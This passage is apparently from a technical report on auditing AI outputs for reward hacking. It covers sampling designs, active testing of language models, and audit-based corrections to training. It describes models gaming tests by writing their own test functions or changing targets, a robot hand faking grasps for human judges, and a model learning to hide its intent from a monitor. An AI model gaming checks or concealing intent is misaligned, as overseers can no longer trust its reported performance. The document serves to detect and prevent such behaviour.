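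In the second case, Neyman allocation taken literally would put all 100 labels in the top tenth, for a standard error of 0.015. That is safe only if the company already knows that the lower-scoring answers are free of faults. If another 100 of the 10,000 answers had the same fault but scored lower, the audit would report an average gap of about 0.05 when the true gap was 0.10, and the small standard error would make the wrong figure look reliable. The even split would have a 43% chance of finding at least one of those answers.

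Rarity matters even more when the company wants to measure a property of the hacks themselves. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) compares estimating a classifier's accuracy with estimating its recall, the share of rare cases that it catches. Uniform sampling is adequate for accuracy, but the number of labels needed for recall is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rare cases. Suppose the company has a filter that catches about half of all hacks and wants to measure that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points. It needs about 100 hacks, and if 1% of answers are hacks, a uniform audit must label about 10,000 answers to find them.

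Narrower score bands help a little. With normal errors and ten labels in each of ten bands, the standard error is 0.045. More bands would hardly reduce it, because four-fifths of the variance in the gap is among answers with the same score. The company can also stratify by something other than score. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that dividing human reviews unequally helps most when an AI judge is reliable on some kinds of output and poor on others. For example, suppose half the tax answers concern payroll, with a spread of 0.2, and half concern inheritance, with a spread of 0.8. Then 80 of 100 labels should go to inheritance, and an equal division would need 136 labels for the same precision.

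### Guessing the spread

The spreads are unknown before labelling, so an auditor might run a pilot: label a few outputs in each stratum, estimate the spreads and divide the remaining labels accordingly. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that this can be worse than ignoring the estimates. The paper studies experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one, where the simple alternative is to use equal group sizes. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, using the estimated spreads helps only if one group's true spread is at least 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the threshold is 1.23. The spreads of the two strata in the normal model differ by a factor of only 1.06, so a small pilot there would mostly add noise.

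Heavy tails make small-sample estimates of spread less accurate, so a pilot can mislead when errors are rare, even though the spreads really do differ. In the example with 5-point errors, ten pilot labels from the top tenth have a 35% chance of including no overrated answer. The estimated spread there would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further labels to the only stratum that needed them. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes the same problem for yes-or-no outcomes and suggests keeping each group's share away from zero.

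The auditor could also predict the spreads from the proxy. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data that people had already labelled in full and revealing only the labels that each method selected. They estimated average human ratings, not average gaps, but ratings and gaps have nearly the same spread within a narrow band because the proxy score hardly varies there.

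Part of the data came from 19 question-answering systems, with 1,000 answers from each. People had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic judge had scored the same answers. The researchers sorted each system's answers into ten bands by the judge's score and divided 250 labels among the bands. They compared proportional allocation with an approximate Neyman rule that used the judge's confidence to estimate the spread within each band.

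The approximate rule reduced mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest reduction, people's verdicts did not vary in the five lowest bands, so the rule helped by moving labels that were wasted there. The largest increase came from the highest band of another system. The judge was almost certain that the answers in that band were supported, so the rule cut the band's labels from 25 to five, but people found only 77% of the answers supported. This kind of mistake is a concern for an auditor looking for overrated outputs, because the rule assigns few labels to top-scoring outputs when the proxy is wrongly confident about them.

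When the researchers made the judges' predictions more confident, error rose in 26 of 27 configurations, some of which used datasets of people's preferences between answers. Making the predictions less confident reduced error in 20, mostly by moving the division of labels back towards proportional. Pilots gave mixed results. When the researchers averaged all the labels within each band, dividing the labels by spreads estimated from a pilot was less accurate than dividing them by the judge's confidence for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two divisions was more accurate than the confidence-based division for 17 of those systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, averaging the two divisions helped in only one of eight cases.

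More accurate estimates for each system didn't always lead to a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, the confidence-based rule led to the wrong system being chosen as best in 2.8% of simulations, compared with 0.9% for proportional allocation. A company that uses audits to choose between two checkpoints should test how often its method leads to the right choice.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation within score bands, which needs no pilot or estimate of the spread. On the preference data, sampling without score bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. An auditor can compare possible bands before labelling anything. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), a measure calculated before people graded any essays reliably predicted which strata would reduce the variance most. More bands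 aren't always better. On one dataset with four kinds of task, five bands per task were more accurate than ten, which would have spread 100 labels over 40 strata.

### Catching underpayment and estimating it

When Henderson and colleagues did their study, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran two separate audit programmes. One examined about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax went unpaid. The other audited returns that looked wrong, and the IRS did not use its results in the estimate. Henderson and colleagues asked whether one sample could serve both purposes.

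As described earlier, estimates based on a model's predictions were biased, while a weighted estimate had almost no bias. The weighted estimate came from a method that the researchers call Adaptive Bin Sampling. With 600 audits a year and the settings that worked best, it proceeds as follows:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts the underpayment on each return.
2. The 480 returns with the highest predictions go straight to audit.
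3. An increasing function converts the predictions into risk values. A steep function makes the highest predictions dominate, and a flat one makes all returns nearly equal.
4. The method groups the other returns into strata with similar risk values, each with at least 120 returns.
5. Each stratum receives a probability proportional to its average risk value, subject to a minimum of a few per cent.
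6. For each of the remaining 120 audits, the method draws a stratum using these probabilities, then a return uniformly within it.

A return's inclusion probability is 120 times its stratum's probability, divided by the number of returns in the stratum. The 480 returns from step 2 have an inclusion probability of 1, so each represents only itself. The estimate for the other 9,000-plus returns is based on 120 audits.

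The next table compares this method with a simpler unbiased one, which mostly audits the returns with the highest predictions and estimates the average from the randomly chosen returns alone. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of the true average.

| Method | Underpaid tax found | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% of audits at random | $41.3 million | 37.4% |
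| About 20% at random | $38.7 million | 29.9% |
| About 40% at random | $33.1 million | 20.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 14.7% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 24.5% |

The fairest comparison for Adaptive Bin Sampling (last row) is the 20% random share, because both choose about 120 audits a year at random. Adaptive Bin Sampling found $1.8 million more and gave a more precise estimate. The gain probably comes from making random selection more likely for returns where large underpayments are more likely, while still giving every return some chance of being audited.

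Unlike Neyman allocation, step 5 ignores how many returns a stratum contains, so a stratum of 5,000 low-risk returns could get fewer audits than one of 200 high-risk returns. Each audit in the large stratum would represent hundreds of returns, and a single unexpected underpayment would change the overall estimate substantially. The minimum in step 5 limits this problem. Basing stratum probabilities on size times spread should give a more precise estimate, but the audits would find less unpaid tax.

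Random audits are also more likely to burden people who owe little. When every audit was random, 53% found less than $200 in unpaid tax, compared with about 37% when the agency followed the highest predictions. For the tax chatbot, the equivalent burden is the time the adviser spends confirming good answers.

### Label savings in tests of language models

Active testing chooses test examples with unequal probabilities and corrects the estimate for that imbalance. It has reduced the number of labels needed to estimate a language model's performance, but the reduction has been moderate, and some attempts have done worse than uniform sampling.

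*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* evaluated Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. A second model, the surrogate, used a few labelled examples to predict where the tested model would do badly. The method sampled more heavily there and corrected for the uneven sampling with LURE, the weighted estimator described earlier. Over budgets of 1 to 400 labels, its squared error was typically 32% lower than that of uniform sampling, which would need about 50% more labels to match it. A surrogate with a tenth as many parameters as the tested model worked well.

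The study scored answers by the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A few examples can then dominate the average, like the rare 5-point errors above, so targeting probably helped more than it would with right-or-wrong grades.

The main failure came from bad labels. On the film reviews, the larger surrogate did poorly when it guided a test of the same large model. Of the 45 examples on which that model had the greatest loss, about 75% had the wrong label in the dataset. Removing examples with high losses solved the problem. An audit that targets large gaps will likewise collect the adviser's mistakes, so a second person should check the most extreme results. The advantage also shrank or disappeared on some harder questions, where the surrogates were weaker.

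An auditor normally runs an audit only once, so they can't see how much the result would change if they repeated it. The study therefore estimated the expected squared error by resampling the weighted results. Its nominal 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time.

LURE did less well when models wrote full answers instead of choosing a label. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), two versions of LURE failed to beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the very large weights LURE gives to questions that are hard for the tested model but easy for the surrogate.

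They replaced the individual weights with strata. A cheaper model answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size, ordered by how varied the answers are. In each stratum, p is the average share of answers that match the most common one, and the number of labels is proportional to

size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75).

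The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result with probability p, and the formula uses it in place of the unknown spread. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so adding 0.75 keeps the chance of selection in any stratum within a factor of 1.67 of the chance in any other, apart from rounding. The formula is therefore a cautious adjustment of proportional allocation. The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same mean squared error.

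| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Approximate Neyman allocation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

On MMLU-Redux, the researchers also separated the effect of stratifying from the effect of dividing the labels unequally. Averaged over budgets of 50 to 800 labels, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the squared error of uniform sampling, their formula had 83.7%, and Neyman allocation with the true spreads had 82.8%. Differences of a few points at a single budget may be noise, because each figure comes from only 3,000 simulated audits. At 100 labels, the formula even appeared to beat Neyman allocation. The averages are more reliable, and they suggest that a cheap model's inconsistency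 can estimate the spread well enough. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check against a key, so it's unclear how well the method would work on open-ended tax advice.

Prediction-powered active testing, which Ashouritaklimi and colleagues proposed in July 2026, subtracts a predicted error from each labelled error before weighting. Once the company has subtracted the expected gap of 0.2u, labelling an answer with a large but predictable gap adds little information. The best probability of selecting an output is proportional to the absolute difference between its actual gap and its predicted gap. The method approximates this probability with a surrogate model and adds a small uniform share so that no output has a near-zero chance of selection.

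With budgets of up to 500 labels, the method generally had lower error than uniform sampling and LURE, although one version had about the same error as uniform sampling on one image dataset. Plain LURE did worse than uniform sampling on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the errors poorly. These experiments covered numerical prediction and image classification, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

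Another approach avoids weights. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to predict the error on every example and averages the predictions, partly because badly chosen weights early in an audit can't be revised later. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the model predicts the errors. In the 2025 study of language models, where the surrogates took little compute and were fixed, it usually did much worse than LURE.

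### A split of 200 labels

Suppose the company has 10,000 answers from its current chatbot and wants both a trustworthy average and a good collection of hacks. It trained the chatbot against one reward model and has four others for comparison. A reasonable division of 200 labels is:

- 120 labels for a random base sample, with 12 from each tenth of the score range.
- 50 labels for a random sample of the top-scoring 500 answers that the other four reward models rate much lower.
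- 30 labels for a random sample of the rest of the top 500, on which the models agree.

The company should fix these numbers before the adviser starts, unless it uses an estimator such as LURE that lets early labels guide later choices.

In the earlier example, the top 500 answers contained 100 hacks, with 60 among the 150 answers on which the models disagreed and 40 among the other 350. The next table compares different splits of the labels, all of which divide the targeted labels in the ratio of five to three. The standard error is for the average gap in the normal model. If the company found no hacks in its sample of the 9,500 lower-scoring answers, it could be 95% confident that the hack rate there was no higher than the figure in the last column.

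| Base labels | Targeted labels | Standard error | Hacks found on average | Hack rate not ruled out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.032 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 160 | 40 | 0.035 | 13 | 2.0% |
| 120 | 80 | 0.040 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 80 | 120 | 0.049 | 36 | 3.9% |
| 40 | 160 | 0.069 | 47 | 7.6% |

Moving 80 labels from the base sample to the targeted one finds about 12 times as many hacks and raises the standard error by a quarter. Moving another 80 less than doubles the number of hacks found and raises the standard error by more than 70%. The best split depends on how much the company values finding a hack relative to a precise average, but anything between 120 and 160 base labels looks sensible.

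The targeted labels also improve the estimate of the hack rate. With 120 base labels, a labelled answer represents about three answers if it is in the disagreement group, ten if it is elsewhere in the top 500, and 83 if it scored lower. If all the hacks are in the top 500, the estimated rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a uniform audit of 200 answers. The company can't be sure they are all there, because finding no hacks in its sample of lower-scoring answers would still be compatible with nearly 250 hacks among them, more than twice as many as in the top 500. It should report that limit alongside the estimate.

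Labeling 30 answers on which the models agree uncovers only three or four hacks on average, but it is the main check on errors the models share. If the company had trained its chatbot against the average of the five models, most of the 80 targeted labels should have gone to these answers.

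## What happens when audited labels are used to correct training?

How much a gold label changes the next update depends on the training method. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

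A hack therefore gains nothing if every other answer to the same prompt also passes, and gains most if it is the only one. Suppose the model writes K programs for a task and the tests accept k of them. Li and colleagues show that each accepted program then has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

With 16 programs, this value is 3.75 if only one program passes, 1.68 for each of four that pass, 0.97 for each of eight, and zero if all 16 pass. A hack that is the only passing program on a hard task therefore pushes the policy about four times as strongly as a hack that is one of eight passing programs, although both have the same proxy score.

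### Removing the reward or reversing it

The auditor must also decide what reward to give a hack that the audit catches. Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and the model writes eight programs, two of which are hacks that pass and six of which fail. The table shows the advantages before division by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the two hacks | Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
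|---|---|---|---|
| Not audited | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Caught, scored as failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught, given the reflected penalty | −1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Scoring the hacks as failures makes all eight rewards equal, so the group has no effect on the policy and doesn't train the model to stop hacking. Li and colleagues instead give each hack a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for an ordinary failure. This penalty is as far below b as a is above it, so it exactly reverses the effect the group would have had if the hacks had been scored as passes.

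The difference is smaller when some programs are correct. If the group has two hacks, two correct programs and four failures, scoring the hacks as failures gives them an advantage of −0.25, because the correct programs raise the average. The reflected penalty gives them −1. Scoring hacks as failures is therefore weakest on tasks that the model can't yet solve without hacking, where a hack also gains most.

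### Fewest passes first

Li and colleagues combine this penalty with a rule for choosing which programs to audit. At each training step, they sort the groups by how many programs passed and audit every passing program in the groups with the fewest passes, until they have checked a fixed share of all passes. Suppose six groups have 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10 passes, and the budget is a third of the 30 passes. They would audit the first three groups, which takes six labels, and then audit the fourth with probability 4/6, for an average of ten labels.

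The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first reduces the total push towards hacks at least as much as any other rule that audits whole groups, chooses them only by their number of passes and gives every caught hack the same reward. The main condition, which is plausible but not guaranteed, is that a label doesn't become more valuable as the number of passes rises. If each pass has an independent 50% chance of being a hack, and training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a label in a group with one pass out of 16 is worth only twice as much as a label in a group where all 16 pass. The advantage is greater if hacks are also more common in groups with few passes. In early LeetCode training, 55% to 63% of labels from the fewest-passes-first rule caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when the researchers chose groups at random.

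These labels don't help much in estimating the average gap. Groups with many passes usually have no chance of being selected, so inverse-probability weighting can't correct the estimate. A company that uses this rule still needs a separate random sample to measure its hack rate.

### Two coding experiments

Li and colleagues tested the rule on two small models that had already learned to hack. In the LeetCode environment, a 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems and could pass by writing its own test function. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target, and could pass by changing the target in its own file. About a quarter of each model's outputs were hacks at the start, and the researchers trained them for 40 more steps.

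On LeetCode, with an audit budget of 33% of passes and the reflected penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. The hack rate over the last ten steps was at most 0.16%. With the same penalty and budget rule, it was 36% to 52% when the researchers audited groups in random order and 46% to 56% when they audited individual programs at random. Both random methods used about twice as many labels, because the budget was a share of passes and hacks kept passing. In the one Countdown-Code run that audited random groups, the hack rate late in training was 50%, compared with 0.08% under the fewest-passes rule.

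The LeetCode hack rate understates how often the models defined their own test function. Under random group audits, 84% to 95% of late outputs did so, but many also solved the problem and so counted as correct. On new problems, these models' hack rate was 32% on the hardest third and 2% on the easiest, although they wrote their own tests almost equally often on both. The targeted rule reduced the share of late outputs that defined their own test function to under 0.4%, but it didn't clearly improve the share of correct programs on LeetCode.

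The researchers audited a fixed number of groups at each LeetCode step to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the choice of groups. Each row of the table is a single run.

| Groups audited | Reward for a caught hack | Late hack rate | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 53.4% | 0 |
| 8 at random | 0.5, as for a failure | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | 0.5, as for a failure | 46.4% | 3,348 |
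| 8 with the fewest passes | −2.5, reflected penalty | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All | 0.5, as for a failure | 3.1% | 5,161 |

Targeted auditing failed when caught hacks lost their reward but received no further penalty. Many of the audited groups then had no effect, while hacks in the other groups were still rewarded. Hacking spread until more than 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes, which the rule did not audit. Without a penalty, even checking every pass was unreliable. Three further runs that did this had late hack rates of 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1%.

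These effects are large, but they come from two environments in which most hacks used one recognizable trick. Penalizing a few examples of a shared trick may discourage the rest, but it might work less well against many unrelated tricks. The researchers also had a reliable automatic checker that they could run on every output. They didn't test larger models or check whether hacking would return in longer training.

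### How many audits are enough?

With an audit budget of 10% of passes, the targeted rule failed in both LeetCode runs, and late hack rates were 40% and 45%. The penalties on caught hacks were too weak to outweigh the rewards for uncaught ones. The rule succeeded in both runs when the budget was raised to 20%, with late hack rates below 0.3%.

When Li and colleagues lowered the reward for a caught hack from −2.5 to −11.5, hacking fell for a while and then returned. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of 16 between −3.75 and 3.75, so a very low reward cannot produce a correspondingly large negative advantage. In the one run they tried, multiplying the audits' effect on the advantages by about three after this division suppressed hacking at the 10% budget.

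They could often predict before training whether hacking would persist or nearly disappear. They added up the advantages that hacks in the starting model's outputs would have after an audit, and checked whether the total was negative. The sign gave the right prediction in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded the prediction in advance. The calculation needs many gold labels, though. One set of 1,000 groups in Countdown-Code had 5,250 passing programs, more than three times as many as the rule audited in a whole run.

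The sign of the total was more informative than its size. In a run that started from a later LeetCode checkpoint, a more elaborate rule made the total more negative than the simple rule did, but led to more hacking (48% against 31%). With the same 20% budget, the simple rule left much more hacking in the run from the later checkpoint than in the run from the earlier one, which suggests that audits should start before hacking becomes entrenched.

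Moya and colleagues derive a similar condition mathematically. In their model, training moves the policy smoothly in the direction g that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest. Let v be the direction that raises the probability of a hack fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. Ordinary training changes the hack probability at the rate v · g. Their correction moves the policy against v, after removing the part of v that lies along g. If w is what remains and λ is the strength of the correction, hacks become less common when

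λ‖w‖² > v · g.

The correction is at right angles to g, so the acceptance rate keeps rising at the same pace. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the correction adds as many correct answers as it removes hacks. Suppose that without the correction, acceptance rises by 3 percentage points per unit of training, with 2 points from hacks and 1 from correct answers. If the correction lowers the hack probability by 3 points per unit, hacks fall by 1 point and correct answers rise by 4.

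The proof assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy can produce. Partial audits can be enough if making the audited hacks less likely also makes the others less likely. Moya and colleagues tested this with a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and a hint in the prompt made it easy to get those right and the others wrong. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

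Li and colleagues had much less success with an adapted version in Countdown-Code. Hacking rose to 65%, but only to 15% when they left out the part that protects the acceptance rate. They had adapted the method because the original made their model collapse within one step, so this isn't a direct test of Moya and colleagues' version. But it shows that a guarantee for smooth, exact updates may not hold for the large, noisy updates of real training.

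### Why did unbiased corrections train worse?

Targeted audits bias the average update because they miss some hacks entirely. Inverse-probability weighting could remove that bias, as it does for estimates of the average gap. In Countdown-Code, the reflected penalty lowers a caught hack's reward by 2, from 1.2 to −0.8. If the company audits each pass with probability 0.28, it can divide that reduction by 0.28, which gives a caught hack a reward of −5.94. The average reward of a hack is then −0.8, the same as if the company had audited every pass.

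An unbiased reward can still produce a biased update. Suppose a group has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. After division by the standard deviation, the caught hack has an advantage of −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks have +0.59 each, because the penalty lowers the group average so much that every other output scores above it. Averaged over all possible audits, the hacks in this group receive almost no net push. In training, late hacking was 19% with this division and 0.8% without it (one run each).

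As Li and colleagues describe it, Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, avoid this problem by correcting the advantages instead of the rewards. They audit a whole group, calculate how the labels change its advantages, and divide that change by the group's audit probability. On average, the update then equals that of a full audit, even after division by the standard deviation.

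Both unbiased methods greatly reduced hacking in Countdown-Code, to below 1% with the reward correction without the division and to between 0.35% and 2.2% with the advantage correction. But in three runs of each, the final models were less accurate on new problems than models trained with the targeted rule, by 6 to 12 percentage points with the reward correction and 8 to 12 points with the advantage correction. On LeetCode, the advantage correction showed no clear loss of accuracy, although accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread.

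The likely cause is noise. In the group of four hacks and four failures, each hack has an advantage of +0.94 without an audit and should have −0.94 after a full audit. With an audit probability of 0.28, the advantage correction leaves it at +0.94 in 72% of cases and sets it to about −5.7 in the rest, so the average is right but no single update is close to it.

A full audit supports this explanation. It has the same average update as the unbiased methods but no sampling noise. In all three runs, the models it trained were within about two points of the targeted rule's models in accuracy, though the targeted rule used 28% as many labels as the full audit. As with the tax authority's yearly estimates, a slightly biased method with little noise did better over a short period than an unbiased method with a lot of noise.

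### Estimation can reverse the order

Sakib and colleagues give priority to groups with more passes, while Li and colleagues give priority to groups with fewer. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues didn't train a model, but used fixed attempts at software tasks to study how to estimate the full-audit update as precisely as possible. A group with many passes can contain more hidden failures, so skipping it may leave more uncertainty about what a full audit would have found. A group with one pass contains at most one hidden failure, but if that failure is a hack, training reinforces it strongly.

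The best order for precision also depends on where the failures are. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the noise in the advantage correction, and those probabilities fell as the number of passes rose. In the one run that used them, accuracy on new problems was 6.8 points higher than with equal probabilities and 1.2 points lower than with the targeted rule. The comparison doesn't count the 5,250 labels used to choose the probabilities. A company would need to check which groups contain its failures before copying either order, because the location of the failures affects both the noise in an estimate and the value of a correction.

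### Buying the labels that would change an update

Some tasks have no test suite. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems by treating each model's most common answer as correct. This worked at first, but reinforcing wrong majority answers made the models more likely to repeat them, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers therefore asked which problems were worth labelling with a reference answer.

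A label's value is measured by how far it would move the advantages of a group of answers. Suppose a model answers 12 five times and 15 three times, so training rewards 12. If 12 is correct, the label changes nothing. If 15 is correct, every advantage changes sign. If both answers are wrong, the correct advantages are all zero, and the change is half as large as when 15 is correct. Formally, the value is the length of the difference between the original and corrected lists of advantages.

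Nobody can calculate a label's value before buying it, so the CARE method predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, using signals such as the spread of answers and the model's internal state. Another estimates how many of the minority answers are correct, which determines how much the label would change. Among problems with unreliable majority answers, CARE buys labels for those with the highest predicted value and drops the rest from training. It also trains on the problems with the most reliable majorities, giving less weight to those with lower estimated reliability.

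The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of model.

| Problems with reference answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by true value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

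Labelling random problems hardly helped, because the model still trained on wrong majorities for many of the others. CARE could beat a method that knew the true values because that method also trained on wrong majorities. It kept every unlabelled problem, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on labelled problems, their results improved. Part of CARE's gain therefore comes from discarding bad training signals, which takes no extra labels.

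Li and colleagues tried the same measure of value in Countdown-Code, using a selection rule that had the true labels in advance. This rule matched the results of their own rule with 648 labels instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups that contained no hacks. A real rule would have to predict the labels, so it would probably save fewer of them. They also tried dropping all unaudited groups from training. Hacking stayed low, but answers grew so long that 34% of those on new problems never reached a solution.

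### Retraining the reward model

These methods all leave the proxy unchanged. If the proxy is a learned reward model, the company can also retrain it with the audited answers added to its training data. One label can then lower the scores of many similar answers that nobody checked.

New labels must be collected as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues showed this in 2017 using simulated comparisons based on each game's true reward. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained policy and gave poor guidance once play improved.

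Bai and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots and called it iterated online training. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best current chatbots, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on all of them, and used those models to train the next chatbots. Their current chatbots wrote high-scoring replies, so this added data on the kind of replies where they had found the reward models least accurate. Reinforcement learning also makes replies less varied, so they collected comparisons from several versions of the chatbot at once.

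Later chatbots had more training data as well as newer data, so the researchers also ran a comparison with equal amounts. Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot whose reward model was trained on a mixture of old and new replies. This is good evidence that labelling replies from an optimized policy improves training more than labelling more replies from the starting model. It doesn't show that labelling only the highest-scoring replies would work even better, because the crowdworkers compared the chatbots' ordinary replies.

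In recent work, researchers choose the new examples more deliberately. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues added the overrated answers their search had found to the reward model's training data, which made later reinforcement learning more stable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used excellent answers to refine rubrics. Similarly, CARE updates its two classifiers after each round with the labels obtained in that round.

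A company that retrains on audited high scorers should include the good ones. Suppose 100 of its 500 top-scoring tax answers are hacks, and 80 of the hacks and 200 of the 400 good answers are long. Only 29% of the long answers are hacks, but if the company adds only the hacks to the training data, the reward model may learn that long answers are bad. Choosing answers by proxy score is much safer than choosing them by the adviser's verdict, because it preserves the mix of good and bad answers at each score.

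Retraining the reward model on audited labels reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. In the normal model, cutting the variance of the errors from 0.25 to 0.10 reduces the expected gap at a score of 3 from 0.60 to 0.27. Further training then pushes the chatbot toward answers the new reward model overrates, so the company must audit again. It also needs fresh answers to measure the remaining gap, because a reward model that has just learned from 200 labelled answers will usually fit them better than the chatbot's next ones. Measuring on those 200 would therefore make the gap look too small.

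### Learning the auditor's blind spots

Every correction of this kind favours hacks that the auditor fails to recognize. Suppose the tax chatbot produces 100 hacks and the adviser would recognize 80 of them. If training eliminates those 80, later audits by the same adviser will find nothing wrong, although the other 20 remain and still earn high rewards.

The reflected penalty can strengthen the hacks that an audit misses. In the earlier group with two hacks and six failures, each hack had an advantage of +0.75 before the audit. If the auditor catches one and misses the other, the penalty lowers the group average to zero, which raises the missed hack's advantage to +1.

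False alarms, where the stricter check rejects a correct program, can also harm training. If the only correct program in a group of eight passes the tests but the stricter check wrongly rejects it, the reflected penalty changes its advantage from +0.88 to −0.88, so training discourages the correct solution. Such false alarms were common in Zhang's stricter tests. A company with a similar check should verify rejections before penalizing the rejected programs, or use a milder correction.

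Human judges have blind spots of this kind. In the project that produced the Pong result, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand, which learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the trick again. Li and colleagues assumed a reliable checker, but they warn that training with a flawed checker would push a policy towards the checker's errors. They point to a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning taught it to hide its intent.

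The best protection is a gold label that training never uses. A second adviser with different expertise and access to the client's documents could grade a small random sample of answers in each round, and the company would keep those grades out of both the reward model and the penalties. If the first adviser finds fewer hacks each round while the second adviser's grades stay the same, the chatbot has probably learned what the first adviser misses. This works only if the two advisers make different mistakes, and the company would lose the check if it started choosing chatbots by the second adviser's grades.
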